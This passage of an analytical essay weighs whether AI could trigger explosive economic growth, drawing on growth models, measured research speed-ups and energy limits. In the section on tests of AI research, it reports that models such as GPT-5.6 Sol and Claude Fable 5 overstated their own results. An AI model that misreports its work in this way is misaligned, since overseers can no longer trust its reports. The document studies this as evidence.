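Kurzweil has accepted the negative result on productivity. He writes in his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*, that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, and he calls this a great economic mystery. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, sees signs that AI is raising productivity only "if you squint", and Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, was still waiting for the boom in late November. However, Chad Syverson, an economist who studies productivity, said in the Kent Clark Center's *AI and growth* survey that the first measured gains would probably understate the real ones and later measurements would overstate them by a matching amount.

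Labour's share of income has kept falling. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers in non-farm business received 53.8 per cent of income in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since records began in 1947, leaving about 46 per cent for capital. If capital's share keeps rising at the rate Nordhaus used, it will reach 80 per cent in about 2097, so another decade of data has barely changed his date. The reasons for the rise are still disputed, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats the objection that much of it reflects housing and companies' power to charge high prices, rather than productive machines.

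Investment has changed the most. Furman expects data centre construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. But when he simulated it with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he found that it had raised GDP by only 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. The accompanying stock market gains bring the total to 0.6 per cent. Both effects come from extra spending and would reverse if the boom ended. The boom is a more favourable sign on Nordhaus's fifth test, because imported servers installed in the United States count as part of its information capital. But companies build data centres because they expect AI to be valuable, so the investment is evidence more of their expectations than of any acceleration in output.

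### The tasks that are hardest to automate

Growth theory offers an explanation for why so much computing has had so little effect. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in a 2018 analysis, model the economy as many tasks, all necessary to some degree. As machines take over a task, it gets cheaper and takes a smaller share of spending. More of the economy then consists of work that machines can't do, and progress in that work limits how fast the whole economy grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that the performing arts grew more expensive as other industries became more productive.

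In this theory, automation can continue forever without speeding up growth. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can settle into steady exponential growth, with people earning a stable share of income. This pattern fits the past two centuries fairly well.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, produced the best-known small estimate of AI's effect. In 2024 he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. 梁 (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese account of the debate, that Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. AI that cut costs by 13 per cent on 5 per cent of all work would give roughly his result.

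The multiplication is reliable for small changes, but its result depends almost entirely on the two numbers used. If AI could halve the cost of half of all work, the same calculation would give 25 per cent, but the method would no longer be reliable because so large a change would alter prices, investment and the tasks themselves. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a forecast that AI will do little of the economy's work by 2034, and it doesn't show what would happen if AI did most of it.

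### When research gets harder

Falling research productivity is another reason to doubt that growth will take off. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They also concluded that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate, a conclusion quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*.

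These figures are less discouraging for the forecast than they look. While the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of researchers produced about five doublings of density. In Jones's research equation, progress accelerates if this ratio is above one and the output of research can be turned into more researchers. Chips are well above that threshold, even though they are the standard example of research getting harder.

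In the economy as a whole, new ideas seem too hard to find for ideas alone to make growth explode. If research effort doubles every 13 years and income per person grows by 2 per cent a year, each doubling of effort yields only about a third of a doubling of income per person.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI would add a second source of growth. Today a richer economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI can replace workers, the economy can invest in both. Doubling every input should then roughly double output, even without new ideas. New ideas add about another third of a doubling, so output more than doubles and growth becomes hyperbolic. They calculate from Bloom's estimates that this holds even if doubling the inputs without new ideas raises output by only 0.68 of a doubling.

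Their second argument does not depend on new ideas. They suppose that AI matches the brain at 10¹⁵ calculations per second, which would cost about $15,000 per artificial worker at 2023 prices. An economy that saved a fifth of its income could then expand its artificial workforce fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year, which they define as explosive growth. The result is very sensitive to the estimate for the brain. Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ would raise the cost to $300,000, twice the highest cost at which the model allows explosive growth, even if the economy saved everything it produced. Cheaper chips or more efficient software would lower the cost.

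The third argument, a reply to the bottleneck theory, concerns a single jump in output. People whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining tasks, so more of those get done too. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula for the gain in output when machines can do an unlimited amount of the automated work. The table shows the formula's results under the pessimistic assumption that tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of one-third).

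| Share of tasks left to people | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | 1,000 times |

Automating 90 per cent of all tasks within ten years would thus mean average growth of about 41 per cent a year, despite the bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their three arguments, because AI labour would not be unlimited. They estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most.

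They also weigh nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation and people's preference for services from other people. They find most of these unlikely to be decisive, often because critics don't say how much growth the obstacle would still allow. On regulation, they point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated the ban. They give about even odds that AI automates most work and causes explosive growth by 2100. They go no higher because the prediction applies growth models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

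Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe a simulation by Epoch AI in which economic growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. When the simulation included obstacles such as uncertain investors and workers who can't change jobs, growth was still 12 per cent once AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks. But the model's default run also predicted 23 per cent growth in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely, and put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about fifty times the largest project announced at the time. They could not fully explain the gap between that figure and actual investment. Investors may be far too cautious, but with a gap this large, the model has probably left out something important.

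### What past data can't detect

Nordhaus's negative results count against his own model of the singularity, but perhaps not against others, as the economist Robin Hanson argues in *Failed Singularity Model*. Hanson thinks the model did even worse than Nordhaus reported, because the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. But he says it is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, and he challenges others to find a simple one that fits the data better.

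*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date, even though capital and labour start out as poor substitutes. Using AI generates data, the data make AI more productive, and the extra output pays for more capital, which generates more data. Eventually capital becomes so productive that machines can take over tasks entirely, and the low elasticity of substitution no longer matters. If AI develops this way, Nordhaus's first test could stay negative until quite late.

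A more general reason to distrust the elasticity is that economists measure it from decades in which businesses bought trucks, lathes and office computers, all of which needed people to run them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that a figure for all capital is a poor guide to how well AI in particular can replace workers. Nordhaus himself gives an example of how abruptly the relationship can change. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none.

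The table above shows the same pattern for an entire economy. Automating the first tenth of all tasks raises output by about 17 per cent. Over ten years, that adds 1.6 percentage points to annual growth, which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary boom. But output multiplies many times over when the last few tasks are automated. An economist who ran all six of Nordhaus's tests shortly before the explosion could therefore get mostly negative results.

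This objection weakens the case against a singularity but doesn't support the case for one, because statistics that would look ordinary either way can't be used to predict whether one is coming. The models also differ in how much warning they imply. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share climbs for decades before growth takes off, while in Epoch AI's model growth is already extraordinary when people still do 70 per cent of tasks. Today's growth rates are strong evidence that the economy is not yet in the situation Epoch AI's model describes.

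### Who would buy the output?

All these models concern production, but growth also depends on what people want to buy. The Australian economist John Quiggin returned to this point in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), which replies to recent arguments about AI and growth and reprints his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. The original, *Singularity draft review* (2005), describes two possible futures if computing keeps getting cheaper. Computers might go on doing mostly what they do now, at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would then fade away. Or digital technology might spread to one industry after another and speed up technical progress in each to match its own, as it had in communications, where Quiggin put technical progress at 70 per cent a year after about 1990.

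The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing. If a 10 per cent fall in price raises use by more than about 10 per cent, total spending on computing rises and its share of the economy grows, but if use rises by less, the share shrinks. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because he thinks steady growth of around 3 per cent a year can continue only if the elasticity stays very close to one.

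Growth can stay steady for decades with an elasticity further above one than he suggests, at least while computing is a small part of the economy. Nordhaus works through a case in which computers start at 2 per cent of spending, their relative price falls by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. After a decade, their share has risen to only 2.6 per cent, and annual growth is 0.06 percentage points higher. At that rate, computers would need about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

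Nordhaus also tested demand directly, using 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending over time, which slowed growth by roughly 0.1 per cent a year, although the share spent on information technology rose. Even if demand were highly elastic, shifts in spending could only raise the economy's growth rate towards that of its fastest-growing sector. Growth without limit would require substitution in production, where computers help to make more computers.

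AI prices are falling much faster than computer prices did, so the answer could come sooner this time. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin 2026) applies the argument to tokens, the small units of text in which companies sell language model output. Quiggin thinks it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In that case, most of the money invested in data centres would be lost.

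The available figures don't settle whether a singularity is approaching. 虎嗅网's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026) reports claims by the investment firm ARK that token use grew 25-fold in a year, while the cost of running AI fell by more than 90 per cent, and by as much as 99 per cent on some tests. Total spending would have risen 2.5-fold if prices fell by 90 per cent, but dropped to a quarter of its earlier level if they fell by 99 per cent. The models also improved during the year, which would have raised demand at any price. ARK's chief executive, Cathie Wood, concluded that American economic growth could reach double digits, although the economy had just grown at an annual rate of 1.5 per cent.

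*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) began the exchange that prompted Quiggin's reply. Moll and Imas, both economists, accept that AI capabilities are exploding. They agree that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth, but only if automation is fast and covers the whole economy, people keep spending on the things that get automated, and firms find buyers for the extra output. AI must also speed up research, and cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. All of these conditions have to hold together. They consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

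Even that would be a great change, since growth of 4.7 per cent a year doubles an economy in 15 years. At 16.6 per cent, the economy would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their forecast that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely, because they would still win if growth peaked at 12 per cent.

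## What tests of AI doing AI research have found

To find out whether AI systems can improve AI, researchers can give them research to do. Growth models and economic statistics can't answer this question. Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. On tasks such as programming, the systems now do about as well as skilled people. They do much worse when they have to come up with an idea and judge for themselves whether it works.

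### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) described a test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had just published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI systems had never seen the paper that introduced this method. They ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and Epoch AI compared the resulting gains with those of the human method.

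OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Epoch AI used only one method, which it chose because it had worked. Most human attempts to invent a training method also fail, so achieving 15 per cent of a published success doesn't mean that an AI has 15 per cent of a typical researcher's ability. The overstated reports are a more serious problem for the forecast, because AI systems that improve their successors without people checking each step would need to detect which of their ideas have failed.

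### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents more freedom. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results. The agents could not have learned the answers in training because the papers were unpublished, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

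The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that most earlier tests covered narrow tasks with easily checked answers, and that success on those tasks had led people to speculate that AI would soon automate its own development.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may harshly judge answers that differ from their own. Still, Epoch AI's study found the same failure. In both studies, the agents could build and run experiments for days, but the research they produced was poor.

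### Comparisons with skilled people

METR compared AI systems with skilled people on the same tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the models usually matched or beat the people on coding and optimisation, where the aim is to make a program run faster or score higher on a fixed measure.

METR also set tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of its staff's job. The staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such judgement tasks, though from a lower starting point.

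Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular staff tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's capabilities index, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

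An AI system that can't complete a research project alone can still make researchers much faster. A person can choose the question, have the AI do the programming, and inspect the results. Several groups have tried to measure how much time this saves.

### Measuring the speed-up

The cleanest measurement covers one small research task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, differences in skill between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. However, the figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people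 are with AI than without it. The task was also one whose result is easy to measure, by timing the program.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from a much larger change. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

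Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or 2.8 times the output. The answer hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If it is a poor replacement, people would have moved their time to other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding at least 20 times as productive to explain the extra code. If it is a good replacement, they would have moved towards coding, and a four- or fivefold gain per hour is enough. Either way, Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.7 and 3.1. (This is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold.)

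Kwa lowers the estimate to about 2.5 because AI probably helps most with the least important code. AI may also write longer programs to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, and a correction of that size would lower the estimate to about 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the whole approach.

Asking researchers directly is less reliable. In the same earlier trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

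### Inside Anthropic

The most influential estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

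The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at its Mythos model, with ordinary progress before and after. The faster pace looks sustained only when the company's unreleased models are included.

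METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips or changing its methods. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors.

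Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

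The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, based its November 2026 update on METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly 80 per cent of the measured acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. They then kept only the runs of their computer model that reached 1.7 by November, and in most of these, superhuman AI researchers arrived in 2027. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

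This procedure is reasonable if the model is roughly right, but the surprise is also a reason to doubt the model. The group says its analysis of where the model went wrong is preliminary. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had relied mainly on how much AI speeds up programming in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated how quickly the gain above normal speed doubles, then extended that trend to the point where companies would rather lose their human programmers than their AI.

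### How a doubling can require ten times the labour

Doubling progress requires researchers to do much more than twice the work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI capabilities improve through better software and more training compute. Cotra estimates that if only software progress speeds up, it must become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2 to 3 times as fast after allowing for doubt about METR's figures. Software progress depends on labour and on computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up, to four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising just to hold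 the new pace. Her final estimate, which is very uncertain, is ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

These estimates measure different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement.

| Source | What the figure measures | Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot | people using a newer AI model instead of an older one | random assignment, one task | 1.8 |
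| Kwa | a researcher's output with AI coding help | growth in code, plus a production model | about 2.5 |
| METR at Anthropic | overall progress in capabilities | scores before and after October 2025 | about 2 |
| Lifland and colleagues | the part of that progress caused by AI | METR's figures | 1.7 |
| Cotra | the value of researchers' labour | working backwards from METR's figures | about 10 |

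Kwa's figure for the spring and Cotra's for the autumn still differ fourfold. Better models by the autumn may explain some of the gap, as may Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code. The difference in how they convert labour into progress matters at least as much. Kwa uses a rule proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. By that rule, doubling the speed takes 3.5 times the labour, whereas by Cotra's estimate it takes about ten times.

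Cotra regards the tenfold figure as alarming because AI labour can keep growing much faster than a company can hire. But if it takes ten times the labour to double the pace of progress, the returns to labour are low, since each doubling of labour has raised the pace by only about 23 per cent.

### Returns to software research

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed ways to measure this ratio and applied them to software. For the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, the ratio is about 0.8, too low for research to accelerate by itself. Estimates for some other kinds of software are above one but far less precise.

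Research staff and computing have grown together in modern AI, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose a company's research staff doubles each year, its computing for experiments quadruples, and the efficiency of its software triples. We can't tell from those growth rates how much the staff and the computing each contributed to the tripling. A forecaster who credits all of it to the staff will expect automated researchers to achieve far more than one who credits most of it to computing.

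This matters because in a software explosion labour grows while the stock of chips stays the same. Suppose that doubling both staff and computing produces 1.4 doublings of efficiency, which is above the threshold. If labour has Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, doubling the staff alone produces 0.55 × 1.4, or 0.77 doublings, which is below the threshold, so progress slows down. More efficient software partly offsets this by letting researchers run the same experiment on fewer chips, but that helps less if they need to run ever larger experiments.

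### Can researchers replace chips?

With a weight of 0.55, more labour always helps, however scarce computing becomes. This depends on an assumption about how easily labour and computing can replace each other (their elasticity of substitution). The table shows how much faster research would go with more artificial researchers and the same amount of computing, if both inputs start with equal weight.

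| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that wants the most research for its money will then use more computing per researcher, and the size of that increase indicates the elasticity.

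In their first version, the elasticity is about 2.6, so labour easily replaces computing and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. In the second, they assume that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The elasticity is then roughly zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra computing.

A simplified example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing falls tenfold relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as much computing per researcher. This strong response gives an elasticity of 2. Now suppose the largest models have also become 100 times as big. The price of a full-sized experiment has then risen tenfold relative to wages, but each researcher can run as many as before. The number of experiments hasn't responded to the price, so the elasticity is zero.

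The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. If they do, ten thousand artificial researchers could test ideas with little computing power and save the big machines for the best ones. If many improvements work only at full size, or fail only there, the researchers will spend most of their time waiting for the big machines. Data on wages and chip prices can't settle this, and four companies over ten years would also be a small sample.

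Later estimates have mostly assumed a value for the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips. Greenblatt's rule and Cotra's calculation both set it to one. Kwa infers a lower limit of about 0.5 from Anthropic's code, but that figure is for substituting code for other work. According to Mowshowitz, METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and reported none that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

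METR's result nevertheless gives some indirect evidence. If the elasticity were close to zero, AI labour could not have caused most of a doubling in progress. Even at 0.5, unlimited labour could only double the speed of software research, and Cotra thinks a doubling of overall progress needs at least that much. So if METR is right about the cause, Anthropic has not yet faced the strictest kind of computing bottleneck, though it still could after labour has grown much further.

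### New ideas in mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can produce original ideas comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026), describes results that OpenAI released that month. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving them exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, and published algorithms that multiply large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible.

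These results show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. They also make a general lack of originality a less likely explanation for the failures in Epoch AI's and Kirgis's studies. Those studies used older models than the best now available, but the kind of problem probably matters more.

OpenAI accompanied the Unique Games proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks whether every step is valid. With such a check, an AI system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures, and developers can use the same check in reinforcement learning. An idea for training a better model can't be checked this way. The researcher has to run an experiment, the result may be partly luck, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Experiments can also take much longer. If a proof takes a minute to check, one computer can check over 500,000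 in a year, but if an experiment occupies a group of chips for a week, that group can run only 52 in the same time.

Some AI research is easy to test. A change meant to speed up a program can be tested in seconds, and AI is already good at this kind of work. METR's pilot task was of this kind. A choice of research direction is much harder to test, because the result may take months to arrive and people may still disagree about what it means.

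A brilliant idea also isn't necessarily useful for building AI. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two long-standing assumptions in computer science with a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model. For one of the problems, 3SUM, the new method reduces the number of steps for n items from about n² to n^1.9992. With a billion items, that saves less than 2 per cent, even if each step takes no longer than before.

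### If research effort grew 25-fold a year

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, because companies have about 2.5 times as much computing for running models each year and each model needs about a tenth as much computing to run. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If AI effort kept growing 25-fold a year after it matched human effort, total research effort would grow hundreds of times faster than it does now, and they think this could well compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

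The projection starts from AI systems that can replace human researchers, but tests show that they can't yet do this for whole research projects. Running 25 times as many copies of an agent doesn't help if they all pursue a poor idea and report that it worked. Many copies could help if even a few had good ideas and another system could pick those out, so the forecast depends heavily on judgement about which ideas are good.

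If AI does acquire that judgement, then by Greenblatt's rule, 25 times the labour would make AI research about six times as fast in the first year, or nine times if computing for experiments also grew 2.5-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no extra computing, it would be less than twice as fast. The AI researchers and their experiments would both need chips, so a company would have to split its new computing between them.

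MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress covers technology in general, not only AI. Much of that progress requires experiments in laboratories, test flights and pilot factories, which do not become ten times cheaper each year even when the software does.

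## Physical limits on exponential growth

Even if AI sped up research and industry, shortages of energy and matter would eventually limit growth. The science writer Adam Becker makes this a central objection to Kurzweil in *More Everything Forever* (2025), his critique of the technology industry's plans for the future.

### Becker's lily pads

Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double the area they cover every few days, spreading from 1 per cent of a pond to all of it within weeks. Becker, in his chapter on Kurzweil, *Machines of Loving Grace*, accepts the arithmetic but points out that the growth has to stop once the pond is full. "Every exponential trend works like this," he writes. Growth either slows into an S-curve or hits a hard limit, often with a crash afterwards, as when bacteria in a dish run out of food.

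Computer chips have a limit of this kind because a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom, and a silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across. Manufacturers can stack transistors in layers, but once transistors stop shrinking, doubling the number on a chip requires doubling its volume. Becker thinks the size limit is very close, because the smallest transistor yet made measures about 0.3 nanometres. However, that was a laboratory device, and transistors in commercial chips are still tens of nanometres across.

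Becker is right that nothing made of matter or powered by energy can grow exponentially forever, but the strength of his objection depends on how much room is left. Lily pads that start with 1 per cent of a pond fill it in fewer than seven doublings. In a pond ten trillion times their starting area, they would take about 43.

### From one planet to 100 billion stars

The world uses about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts) of energy. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, projects this use forward at 2.3 per cent a year, which is close to the historical rate and multiplies energy use by ten each century. The Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 1.9 × 10¹³ times current use, so energy use would match it in roughly 1,300 years.

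At a factor of ten per century, growing from the output of one Sun to that of a hundred billion, about one for each star in the Milky Way, would take another 1,100 years. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but even if their total light were ten times lower, growth would reach that limit only a century earlier. Growth would have to slow before then, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and nothing could cross it in time. Undark's *Book Review* reports that Becker uses almost the same figures.

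Growth reaches the limits much sooner if it is as fast as some AI forecasts suggest. The table starts from 20 terawatts and assumes that energy use grows as fast as the economy. It includes a growth rate of 30 per cent a year, which Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth.

| Energy use reaches | 2.3% a year | 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| all sunlight that reaches Earth | 390 years | 35 years | 13 years |
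| the Sun's total output | 1,330 years | 117 years | 44 years |
| the output of 100 billion Suns | 2,430 years | 213 years | 81 years |

With yearly doubling, a civilisation that used all the Sun's light in year 44 would need sixteen Suns by year 48, but the nearest other stars are more than four light-years away. A better power source would not help for long. Even if machines could turn the Sun's whole mass into energy, which fusion comes nowhere near doing, they would use it up in about 43 more doublings.

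Murphy uses his calculation to illustrate how absurd it is to extend the trend blindly. He does not expect energy use to follow it, and he notes that growth in energy use has already slowed over the past fifty years.

### Expansion at a fixed speed

Spreading through space cannot keep an exponential going. Suppose a civilisation expands in every direction at speed v. After t years it has reached a sphere with the volume

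volume = (4/3) × π × v³ × t³

If stars are spread evenly, the resources of a civilisation expanding at a constant speed grow with the cube of time. After t years, the annual growth rate is about 300 ÷ t per cent, which is about 2.3 per cent after 130 years and 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years. A faster civilisation reaches more stars, but its percentage growth rate falls just as quickly.

Cubic growth is also the best case. The Milky Way is a disc only about a thousand light-years thick, so once the expansion fills that thickness, growth within the galaxy is at most quadratic in time. Space beyond the galaxy is mostly empty.

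A civilisation could still grow exponentially for a while by making fuller use of the region it has already reached. After that, its growth is limited by how fast it can reach new space. Between year 100 and year 10 million, the volume within reach grows by a factor of 10¹⁵, or about fifty doublings, which would take fifty years at one doubling per year.

The light-speed limit poses a serious problem for Kurzweil's sixth epoch, which he presents as the culmination of the law of accelerating returns. If the speed of light is an absolute limit, which he doubts, the law has to fail during that epoch. Intelligence could still expand across the cosmos, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

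### Waste heat

Growth on Earth would run into trouble long before it used all the sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple model of this balance, which reduces to

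(T ÷ T₀)⁴ = 1 + Q ÷ S

Here T₀ is the average surface temperature without waste heat, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and T is the temperature with it. Q is the waste heat per square metre, and S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre.

Waste heat, Q, is now only 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the extra warming from greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam consider two danger levels: rapid warming of 6 degrees, which might make ecosystems collapse around the world, and warming of 42 degrees, at which the planet could start losing its water. By their equation, waste heat would have to reach about 500 times today's level for the first and 4,300 times for the second. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, that would take about 270 and 360 years, and Murphy finds that the oceans would reach boiling point in just over 400. If energy use doubled every year, warming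 would reach the two danger levels in about 9 and 12 years.

Solar power adds less heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Even perfectly black panels add heat equal to at most 30 per cent of the energy they collect, which is the share Earth would otherwise have reflected. But panels on the ground can't collect more sunlight than reaches the planet. Sunshades in space could offset some of the warming, though they would also dim the light the panels use.

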